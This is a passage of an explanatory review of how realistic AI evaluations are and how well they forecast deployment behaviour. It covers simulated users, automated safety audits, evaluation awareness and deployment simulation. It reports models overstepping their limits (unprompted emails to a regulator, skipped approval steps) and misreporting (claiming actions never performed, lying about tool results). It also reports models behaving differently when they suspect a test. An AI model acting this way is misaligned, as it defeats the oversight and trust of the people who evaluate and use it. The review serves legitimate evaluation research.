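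Feedback can also be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a shopping task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item. The researchers had made the site send a false success message, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order. Across the altered tasks, four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in at least 99% of their runs, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of their runs, but more than half of those declarations were also wrong.

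Real devices can mislead an agent even without interference. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same commands in a simulated home and a real one. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera in the real home recorded 42 brief failures. In one set of five, a tenth of a second after the command, the software usually reported that a light was off while the camera still showed it on. Zhan and colleagues didn't record the agent's confidence, but their result suggests that an agent could learn to trust quick status reports in simulation and then be overconfident in a real home where the report comes before the light changes.

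### The same task with more and less realism

Almost all of these comparisons change other things along with realism. SWE-bench Pro is closer to a programmer's job than writing a single Python function, but its problems are also much longer and harder, and the agent has more information and tools. Greater overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro therefore wouldn't show that realism was the cause. Two studies come closer to a fair test by giving agents the same questions in more and less realistic settings.

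In one comparison, Xuan and colleagues trained agents to answer factual questions using a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, then tested them on the same kind of questions with live web search, which a deployed agent would use. Accuracy rose sharply, although they had expected the web to be harder because its results are noisier. The table shows the results for SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions, before any training in calibration.

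| Model | Correct, fixed Wikipedia | Calibration error, fixed Wikipedia | Correct, live web | Largest possible overconfidence, live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 0.61 | 76% | 24 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 0.44 | 70% | 30 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 0.29 | 85% | 15 points |

The last column follows from arithmetic, since a model that is right 76% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 24 points, even if it is always 100% sure. The 3B model was overconfident by about 60 points with the old, fixed copy of Wikipedia, so live search, the more realistic tool, must have cut its overconfidence by more than half. It did so by improving the model's answers, which doesn't show that the model got better at judging them. The old copy probably lacked many of the answers, yet the model was still about 96% confident when using it.

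In the other study, realism made the task harder. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote 41 questions of the kind a financial analyst might face and assembled a folder of documents that contained the answers. In the clean version, an agent received only the relevant documents. In the buried version, it received the whole folder and had to find them, as an analyst would. Each agent answered every question three times in each version and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Sánchez published confidence bands for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, from which their overconfidence scores can be calculated.

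| | Sol, clean | Sol, buried | Fable 5, clean | Fable 5, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82.9% | 78.9% | 89.4% | 80.5% |
| Mean confidence | 98.5% | 97.7% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Overconfidence score | +15.6 points | +18.9 points | +2.3 points | +7.7 points |

(The buried figures for Fable 5 leave out four wrong answers for which it gave no confidence.)

Both models were less accurate in the buried version, but their confidence fell by less than their accuracy, so overconfidence rose by about three points for Sol and five for Fable 5. Fable 5's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both versions, with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 on the published bands. Sol's ratings were of little use in either version because it gave at least 90% confidence to every answer in the clean version and nearly every answer in the buried one.

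These changes are close to what the hard-easy effect would produce at the rate seen in Juslin and colleagues' quiz sets, so the buried folder may have affected calibration only by making the questions harder. Sánchez had no equally difficult clean version, which could have ruled this out.

The changes are also small compared with the uncertainty. Each of the 41 questions was repeated three times, but repeats of the same question aren't independent. If a question's success rate typically shifted by 30 points between versions, the average change would have a standard error of nearly five points. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, which would make both models look too confident. Agents also had to answer once they ran out of their search allowance. This happened in 55% of Fable 5's buried attempts and none of its clean ones, so some of the fall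 in its confidence may reflect an interrupted search.

More access to the real task doesn't necessarily improve an agent's forecasts. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 how long they would take to rebuild software. They made estimates from the task description alone, with the program's documentation added, or with a working computer they could explore. Neither model's estimates became consistently more accurate with more information. Sol's estimates were already too long, and extra information made them longer. Agents can evidently be too pessimistic about time while being too optimistic about success, so general overconfidence doesn't explain both errors.

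Agents also have more reason to sound confident in real work than in a neutral test. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence, first when simply asked and then in a game where a user decided whether to delegate each question to it. In the game, its overconfidence doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points, and the difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 to 13.9 points. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 74% of the time in the game, compared with 87% outside it.

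The questions were no harder in the game, so the hard-easy effect can't account for this. The game changed the consequence of stating high confidence. If a company measures an agent's calibration in a neutral test and then deploys it where confident answers win the agent more work, the agent's confidence estimates could become much less trustworthy, even if it solves just as many problems.

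## Experiments that make AI evaluations more realistic

Before a company releases an agent, its evaluators have to judge how closely the test results will match the agent's behaviour in real use. Researchers have begun to check this by making tests more realistic and seeing whether the results change. Their experiments show how far off an evaluator would be if they used the result of a simpler test to forecast the result of a more realistic one. Because the researchers don't ask evaluators to state probabilities, the experiments can't show whether evaluators are overconfident.

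### Simulated customers

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent changes orders or bookings in a database while following a company's rules, and a second language model plays the customer. An automatic check then compares the final database with the correct one. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. Across 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The nine-point difference is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, although each figure comes from only three runs.

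The researchers then asked people to play the customers in 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They defined difficulty by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%. The gap was larger at some levels. On the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 39.0% with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates success on hard tasks and overstates it on moderate ones.

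Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, making the task look impossible. If true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of 14%, and tasks with three successes would average 57%. The observed gaps are larger, so simulation probably was misleading on some tasks. But with only three tasks at each level, the exact pattern is uncertain. A fresh set of simulated runs on the same tasks would have avoided regression to the mean.

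Seshadri and colleagues call the average gap across levels, 15.1 points, an expected calibration error. The name makes sense only if an evaluator uses the simulated success rate as a forecast of the real one.

The size of the error also depends on which customers the agent will serve. On the same tasks, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap is larger than the gap between any two simulators, and task difficulty can't explain it. A simulation could closely match the results for one group and still be wrong about another.

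A larger comparison found that simulated customers were usually too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators as the customers, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong.

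An evaluator who ran the most favourable simulator once on every task would get a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 84%, which excludes the rate with people. More runs would narrow the interval around the wrong number, so the evaluator would become more confident but no more accurate, as Oskamp's readers did.

Some of the gap between simulators and people is ordinary variation. Zhou and colleagues also grouped tasks by difficulty, but they used the average over all the simulators, which makes regression to the mean less of a problem. Success rates differed by about 8 points on average between groups of people, while most simulators differed from people by 10 to 14 points.

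When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, acting as a simulated customer, a prompt based on their findings about real customers, some features of its language became more human, but its average error in predicting success rates rose from 18 to 29 points. Although the trial covered only 50 tasks, it suggests that physical fidelity (how human the simulated customer sounds) can improve while functional fidelity (how well it substitutes for a real one) gets worse.

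People playing customers aren't fully realistic either. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those in simulation. Some participants had misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers don't need instructions telling them what they want to buy, although they can be vague or impatient.

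Errors in grading add to errors in simulation. In Zhou's study, the people playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the automatic check recorded as failures. Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that such errors multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity through badly chosen tasks, 20% through simulation and 25% through grading, it keeps 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and errors can also cancel, since an easy customer makes the agent look better and an overly strict check makes it look worse. Caban's more secure claim is that agreement between graders on the score of a simulated conversation is no reason to be more confident about how the agent would perform with real customers.

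### Simulated and altered environments

Language models can also simulate the software that an agent uses. *EnvSimBench* compared seven models' predictions with what the real software did. All seven were almost always right when an action changed nothing, but they did badly when it changed several stored values. For actions that changed three to six values, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the correct reply message 76.5% of the time but the correct stored values only 8.5% of the time. An agent that saw only the message would usually have no sign that the stored values were wrong.

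Simulator errors can make weak agents look competent. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a text-adventure game simulated by a language model. A very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B, appeared to complete 85 of 200 tasks. When the researchers replayed its actions in the real game, all 85 attempts failed. The larger Qwen3-1.7B had 69 false successes, and GPT-5 had none. Huang and colleagues think the simulator left out obstacles that would have stopped the weaker agents.

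Replaying recorded actions in the real game is a strict test, because a replay can't try something else when it meets an obstacle, as an agent could. Qwen3-32B completed 97% of the tasks in the real game and 100% in the simulated one, so the simulator estimated its success rate to within three percentage points. However, only 49% of its simulated solutions worked when replayed.

The simulator also ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. An evaluator could therefore have been fairly confident about which agents were better while greatly overestimating the weakest ones.

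Huang and colleagues reduced the smallest agent's false successes from 85 to 19 by training the simulator to preserve the agent's decisions. The training rewarded simulated text that made the next recorded action about as likely as the real text did. Text similarity would have been a poor target because, on a simulated shopping page, removing the product the agent needed left the similarity score at 0.96, while removing irrelevant products lowered it to 0.80.

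Real software also changes in ways that fixed tests don't capture. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers identified assumptions behind successful solutions, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changed the environment so that one no longer held. They kept the task's goal the same and didn't tell the agent what had changed. Average success across seven models fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points on three sets of tasks. The table gives the results for the four strongest models on the first set.

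| Agent | Original environment | Altered environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi and DeepSeek in the original environment but about 12 points worse in the altered one. A company that relied on the original scores to choose between them could pick the agent that handles change less well.

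The drops don't predict how much worse agents will do in deployment, because Singh and colleagues kept a change only if it broke the original solution and GPT-5.5 could still complete the task at least once. If one real task in ten involved a change like this, average success on the first set would fall by about 3 points, not 31. Selecting changes this way may also have favoured GPT-5.5.

Much of the difficulty was in identifying the change, since telling the agents what had changed recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Agents that noticed the change also didn't always act on it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% and Grok in only 47%.

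### How an automated safety audit works

Safety evaluations often measure how an AI model behaves in situations that would be dangerous or rare in real use. Many developers and outside evaluators use Petri, an automated auditing tool released by Anthropic. An "auditor" model receives a short instruction describing the behaviour to test. It then invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results whenever the audited model uses a tool. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several scales, including how concerning the behaviour was.

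Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make these audits more realistic. They measured realism by showing a copy of the audited model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real conversation, and asking which seemed more like real use. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit, so it would be 50% if the model couldn't tell them apart.

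In Ahlqvist and colleagues' main method, the auditor writes several drafts of each step, revises them using criticism from a copy of the audited model, and continues with the version that the copy judges most realistic. The researchers compared this method with ordinary audits that used the same 149 instructions.

| Audited model | Realism win rate, ordinary audit | Realism win rate, refined audit | Concerning behaviour |
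|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The refined audits scored higher on realism for all four models, but the scores were still far from 50%. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because a copy of the audited model both chose the steps and helped score the result. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not check the realism scores against human judgement.

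Audits may look artificial partly because they stage crises, while most real conversations are mundane. To remove that difference, the researchers started some audits with the first message from one of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. With the better of their two methods, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was still below 20%, so the invented surroundings were recognisable even when the task was ordinary.

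### Why the models behaved differently

The refined audits were subtler, more gradual and longer. They were altered in the same way for every model, but the models responded differently.

In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It tended to do this when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to contact. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised concerns within the organisation instead.

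Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when an ordinary audit openly asked for something harmful. In the refined audits, the harmful request was part of routine work, and Sonnet often complied even after noting in its reasoning that the request was a problem. Opus 4.8 became more likely to agree with a sympathetic user who disputed its assessment. In long tasks, it also claimed to have performed actions it had not performed and skipped steps that needed approval.

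A rise in concerning behaviour could mean that the models were less suspicious or that the requests were harder to refuse. Ahlqvist and colleagues' account mostly supports the second explanation. The refined audits changed the content of the test as well as its appearance, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much the models had been behaving better because they suspected a test.

A cleaner comparison would keep the scenario fixed and change only the surroundings. Ahlqvist and colleagues came closer to this by running the audited model inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, instead of an invented one. Across 24 coding instructions, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 21%, but the other four models gained at most three points. Most models showed slightly more concerning behaviour, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 showed slightly less. Because realism improved so little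 for most models, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of fully realistic surroundings.

Realism can also reduce concerning behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave lowered measured sabotage to nearly zero. Because realism can either increase or reduce concerning behaviour, an evaluator can't correct the results of an unrealistic audit by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

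### Recognising a test

Low realism can also affect a model's behaviour by revealing that it is being tested. The model's recognition of this is called evaluation awareness. Pilots in a routine check may similarly expect an engine to fail. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it, and each requires a different measurement.

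*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations, using 746 transcripts. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones. Newer models are now in use and may well score higher still.

Part of this success could come from differences in subject matter. Agent sessions made up 44% of the real transcripts and 24% of the tests. Labeling every chat a test and every agent session real would give an AUROC of about 0.60. The models did much better than that, but similar differences may explain some of their advantage.

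The choice of questions and transcripts also affects the results. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could lower AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the difference between the lowest- and highest-scoring OpenAI models (0.78 and 0.83). They therefore chose questions separately for each model. All the models also tended to judge conversations written by Claude to be more real.

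A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper bound, provided the models answer honestly. The rate at which models mention being tested without being asked gives a lower bound, and it varies greatly between tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a set of audits in which some models voiced suspicion 17% to 21% of the time. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which was not a safety audit, found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

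If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. In each model, a simple measure of that activity distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts contained no sign that it knew it was being tested.

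The internal measure also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. This is less surprising because all the prompts in that comparison came from the same test and very few answers mentioned testing, which left little variation to predict.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Some of the best evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested comes from experiments that alter their internal activity. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that making models more or less aware of a test significantly changed their safety behaviour, by amounts that varied between models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned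 being tested less often and misbehaved more.

This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. But the suppressed features might also help a model notice a fraudulent request from a real user. If so, suppressing them would make it behave worse in real use too, and the experiment would overstate the effect of recognising a test.

Studies disagree about whether models behave differently when they mention being tested. Bharadwaj summarises work by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates measured safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study from the same year in which mentioning tests had little effect on behaviour.

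One possible reason for the conflict is that a model can keep acting on its recognition of a test even when its reasoning no longer mentions it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a certain Python coding style more often in tests than in real work. They then removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, but its use of the style still differed by 7 points between tests and real work. In a smaller experiment with another model, the remaining gap was 65 points. A study that removes only these mentions could therefore find little change even if recognition affects behaviour. However, these models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

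Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model more cautious. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when it described the situation as a test of instruction-following than when it described it as a test of its boundaries. An evaluator who knows only how often a model mentions tests therefore can't tell whether the results are too reassuring or too alarming.

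Giving no estimate can be reasonable in that situation. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The evaluator had behavioural results but too little confidence that they would hold in real use.

### Whether realism pulls a test away from its purpose

A more realistic audit may no longer test the behaviour it was designed to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judge models score how closely each audit followed its original instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The refined audits scored lower for every audited model. The drop was modest for three of them, but the score for audits of GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

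This drift doesn't seem to explain the main results. Among audits that followed their instructions about as closely as before, realism still improved and GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour still fell. But those audits weren't a random selection, and their instructions may have been easier to turn into realistic scenarios.

Some of the drift also looks avoidable. GPT-5.5's criticism of the drafts mentioned the purpose of the audit only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic, the audits followed their instructions more closely again, although this check covered only ten audits. Using the same critic for every model would also make scores easier to compare. If each model helps to shape its own audit, a difference between two models' scores may reflect different tests as well as different behaviour.

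How much realism an evaluator needs depends on the question. With a budget similar to that of the refined method, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches. The worst behaviour found this way was more concerning than in the refined audits, but the transcripts were less realistic. Such a search can show whether a model can be led to do something harmful, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model would do it in ordinary use, because it selects the worst attempt.

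Many safety tests can't be completely realistic because the situations they test are too rare in real use. Suppose a model comes across evidence of serious fraud in one conversation in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one such case. Evaluators therefore have to stage the situation, as flight instructors stage engine failures, and make everything around it as realistic as they can. They can then estimate what the model does when it finds fraud, but estimating how often it will find fraud requires records of real use.

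## Forecasting deployment behaviour from safety tests

Before a release, evaluators may want to know which of several models misbehaves most (ranking), whether a new model will misbehave more or less often than the one it replaces (direction), or how often it will misbehave (rate). A test can predict one of these correctly and the others incorrectly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives test and live figures for hateful content from four OpenAI models. The test used "challenging prompts", real messages from ChatGPT users that had led earlier models to misbehave. The live rate is the share of ordinary ChatGPT replies that an automatic grader flagged.

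| Model, in order of release | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Live rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

With each new release, the test result and the live rate moved in the same direction. But the test ranked the models incorrectly, placing GPT-5 third when it had the lowest live rate. The share of unsafe replies on the test was also much higher than the live rate, about 1,000 times higher for GPT-5 and 120 times for GPT-5.2. Some excess is inevitable with prompts chosen for their difficulty, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's safety tests, notes that error rates on such prompts don't represent average use. But the size of the excess changes from model to model, which makes the live rate hard to forecast from the test.

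Calibration concerns only the rate. A forecast of 39 hateful replies per 100,000 gives each reply a 0.039% probability of being hateful, and it is well calibrated if about that share turn out to be hateful. A test can get the ranking and direction right even if all its forecast rates are ten times too low.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues try to forecast the rate directly, with a method they call Deployment Simulation. They randomly sample messages that users sent to the current model, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's live replies. Because the sample is random, the method is a form of representative design.

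The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the later forecasts, which were blind but did not all precede deployment. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

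### Direction

In the best-known result, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. A forum post, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes these percentages to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two right.

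Three of the six failures of the challenging prompts involved extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of those prompts, so the test did not predict a direction. It was right in seven of the other ten cases.

The 13 cases are also those in which the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which nobody could have known before the release. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. In only a few cases did the two methods disagree about the direction of the change, or one give no answer. Only the simulation was right in six cases and only the challenging prompts in two, a difference that would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (P = 0.29). On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times. These results matter less, because small changes are less important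 and chance variation can easily reverse them.

Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so any error that affected both equally cancelled out. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies in simulation and from 32.0 to 70.4 in live use. The forecast direction was right, but the forecast rate for GPT-5.1 was little more than half the real one.

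### Rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The published figures for GPT-5.4 agree with this, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have been about as accurate. The table compares the two approaches, using the published rates for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

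| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Simulation | Reusing GPT-5.2's live rates |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Within a factor of two | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Largest error | 21-fold | 5-fold |
| Correlation with live rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Closer forecast where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Closer forecast where it changed less | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

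The registered statistical test gave no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall than the old rates (P = 0.66). Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 across 60 forecasts for three models, but any method that separates common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones will produce a high correlation, because some kinds are over a hundred times as common as others.

The old rates predicted well because many kinds of misbehaviour were about as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. However, they can't predict a change, and the simulation was usually closer when one occurred. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the simulation predicted 198. A developer deciding whether to release a model should care most about these changes.

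The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2. OpenAI's summary describes the worst errors as roughly ten times larger than the typical one but does not mention this case.

The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when forecasting safety. A company that relied on these forecasts would have had many more bad surprises than good ones.

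Williams and colleagues gave single numbers without ranges, so these results test the forecasts but not how confident the forecasters were in them. An evaluator could use the errors to estimate a range. For GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of four of the live rate, so the evaluator might give the next forecast a fourfold margin in each direction. This margin would be rough, because the 20 forecasts are for one model and share many causes of error, and it would need checking on later releases.

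### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users start asking for different things, or because the simulated system doesn't work like the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own live conversations. Since the conversations and the model were the same as in deployment, any remaining difference from the live rates came from the simulated system or from chance.

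Differences between the test system and the live one accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed theirs. For two models this similar, how closely the test copied the live system mattered more than changes in what people asked.

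OpenAI repeated this check in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave a median error of 1.2-fold for prohibited content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar misbehaviour. These figures measure how well the simulation reproduces a known result, so they don't show that its forecasts were accurate. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. Each improvement to a forecasting method creates this problem unless the developer keeps the old version running long enough to score it.

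The model is also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed and 5.4% of live conversations as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the traditional ones. The traditional tests included mathematics competition problems and coding exercises, which are easy to recognise from their format. The close match between replayed and live conversations is expected, because a replay differs from a real conversation only in its last reply.

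### Agents and their tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because a single session can involve hundreds of tool calls. If a new model could act on real systems during a test, it might delete data or leak secrets. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. The imitator was then given access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the imitator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so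 the result may somewhat overstate how realistic the simulation was. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 was a more useful check, and it gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

Test recognition may again be a problem with agents. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed coding sessions, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap between 0.76% and 9.6% could reflect Astra's greater tendency to mention tests. OpenAI also found almost the same amount of reasoning about grading and monitoring in live and replayed sessions. Astra still had far fewer severe flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded sessions where either model mentioned a test.

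### Public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates in live use.

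The public data ranked the models moderately well. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their replayed and live rates, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. In the main study, which used three of the models, replaying WildChat conversations identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error in rates was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations.

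Some errors were much larger than the average, and covering 95% of the WildChat forecasts would require a margin of about elevenfold in each direction. The errors were also about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the long tasks that people now give to agents.

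Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, the automated auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because WildChat consists of ordinary chats and Petri uses staged crises. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common failures, such as giving in to users too easily, rather than rare and serious ones.

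The agreement doesn't show that either test predicts deployment, since the study had no live data from the other companies. The judge might also favour models from its own developer, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, o3, but it is also an OpenAI model and could share that preference.

### A company grading itself

OpenAI supplied the models, conversations and grader for this work, and chose which kinds of misbehaviour to track. Registration makes selective reporting harder, and Williams and colleagues disclosed mistakes that had made their method look better. They had copied one of GPT-5.2's live rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Correcting this raised the P value for the comparison with the old rates from 0.20 to 0.66. They also corrected an error in the forecasts based on challenging prompts. The simulation still did better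 than those forecasts (P = 0.047), but the researchers no longer treat that as a confirmed prediction, because they had already seen the outcomes.

An outsider can check this arithmetic but not the data behind it. Another limitation is that the same grader is used before and after release, so if it misses a subtle kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, an approach that would stop working if models learned to hide their intentions.

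The results cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. People may also use a more capable model for purposes that don't appear in old conversations. This caused only modest errors for the GPT-5 models because they were similar enough to each other, so the results give little evidence about how large the errors would be for a model that can do much more than its predecessor.

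### What no failures can show

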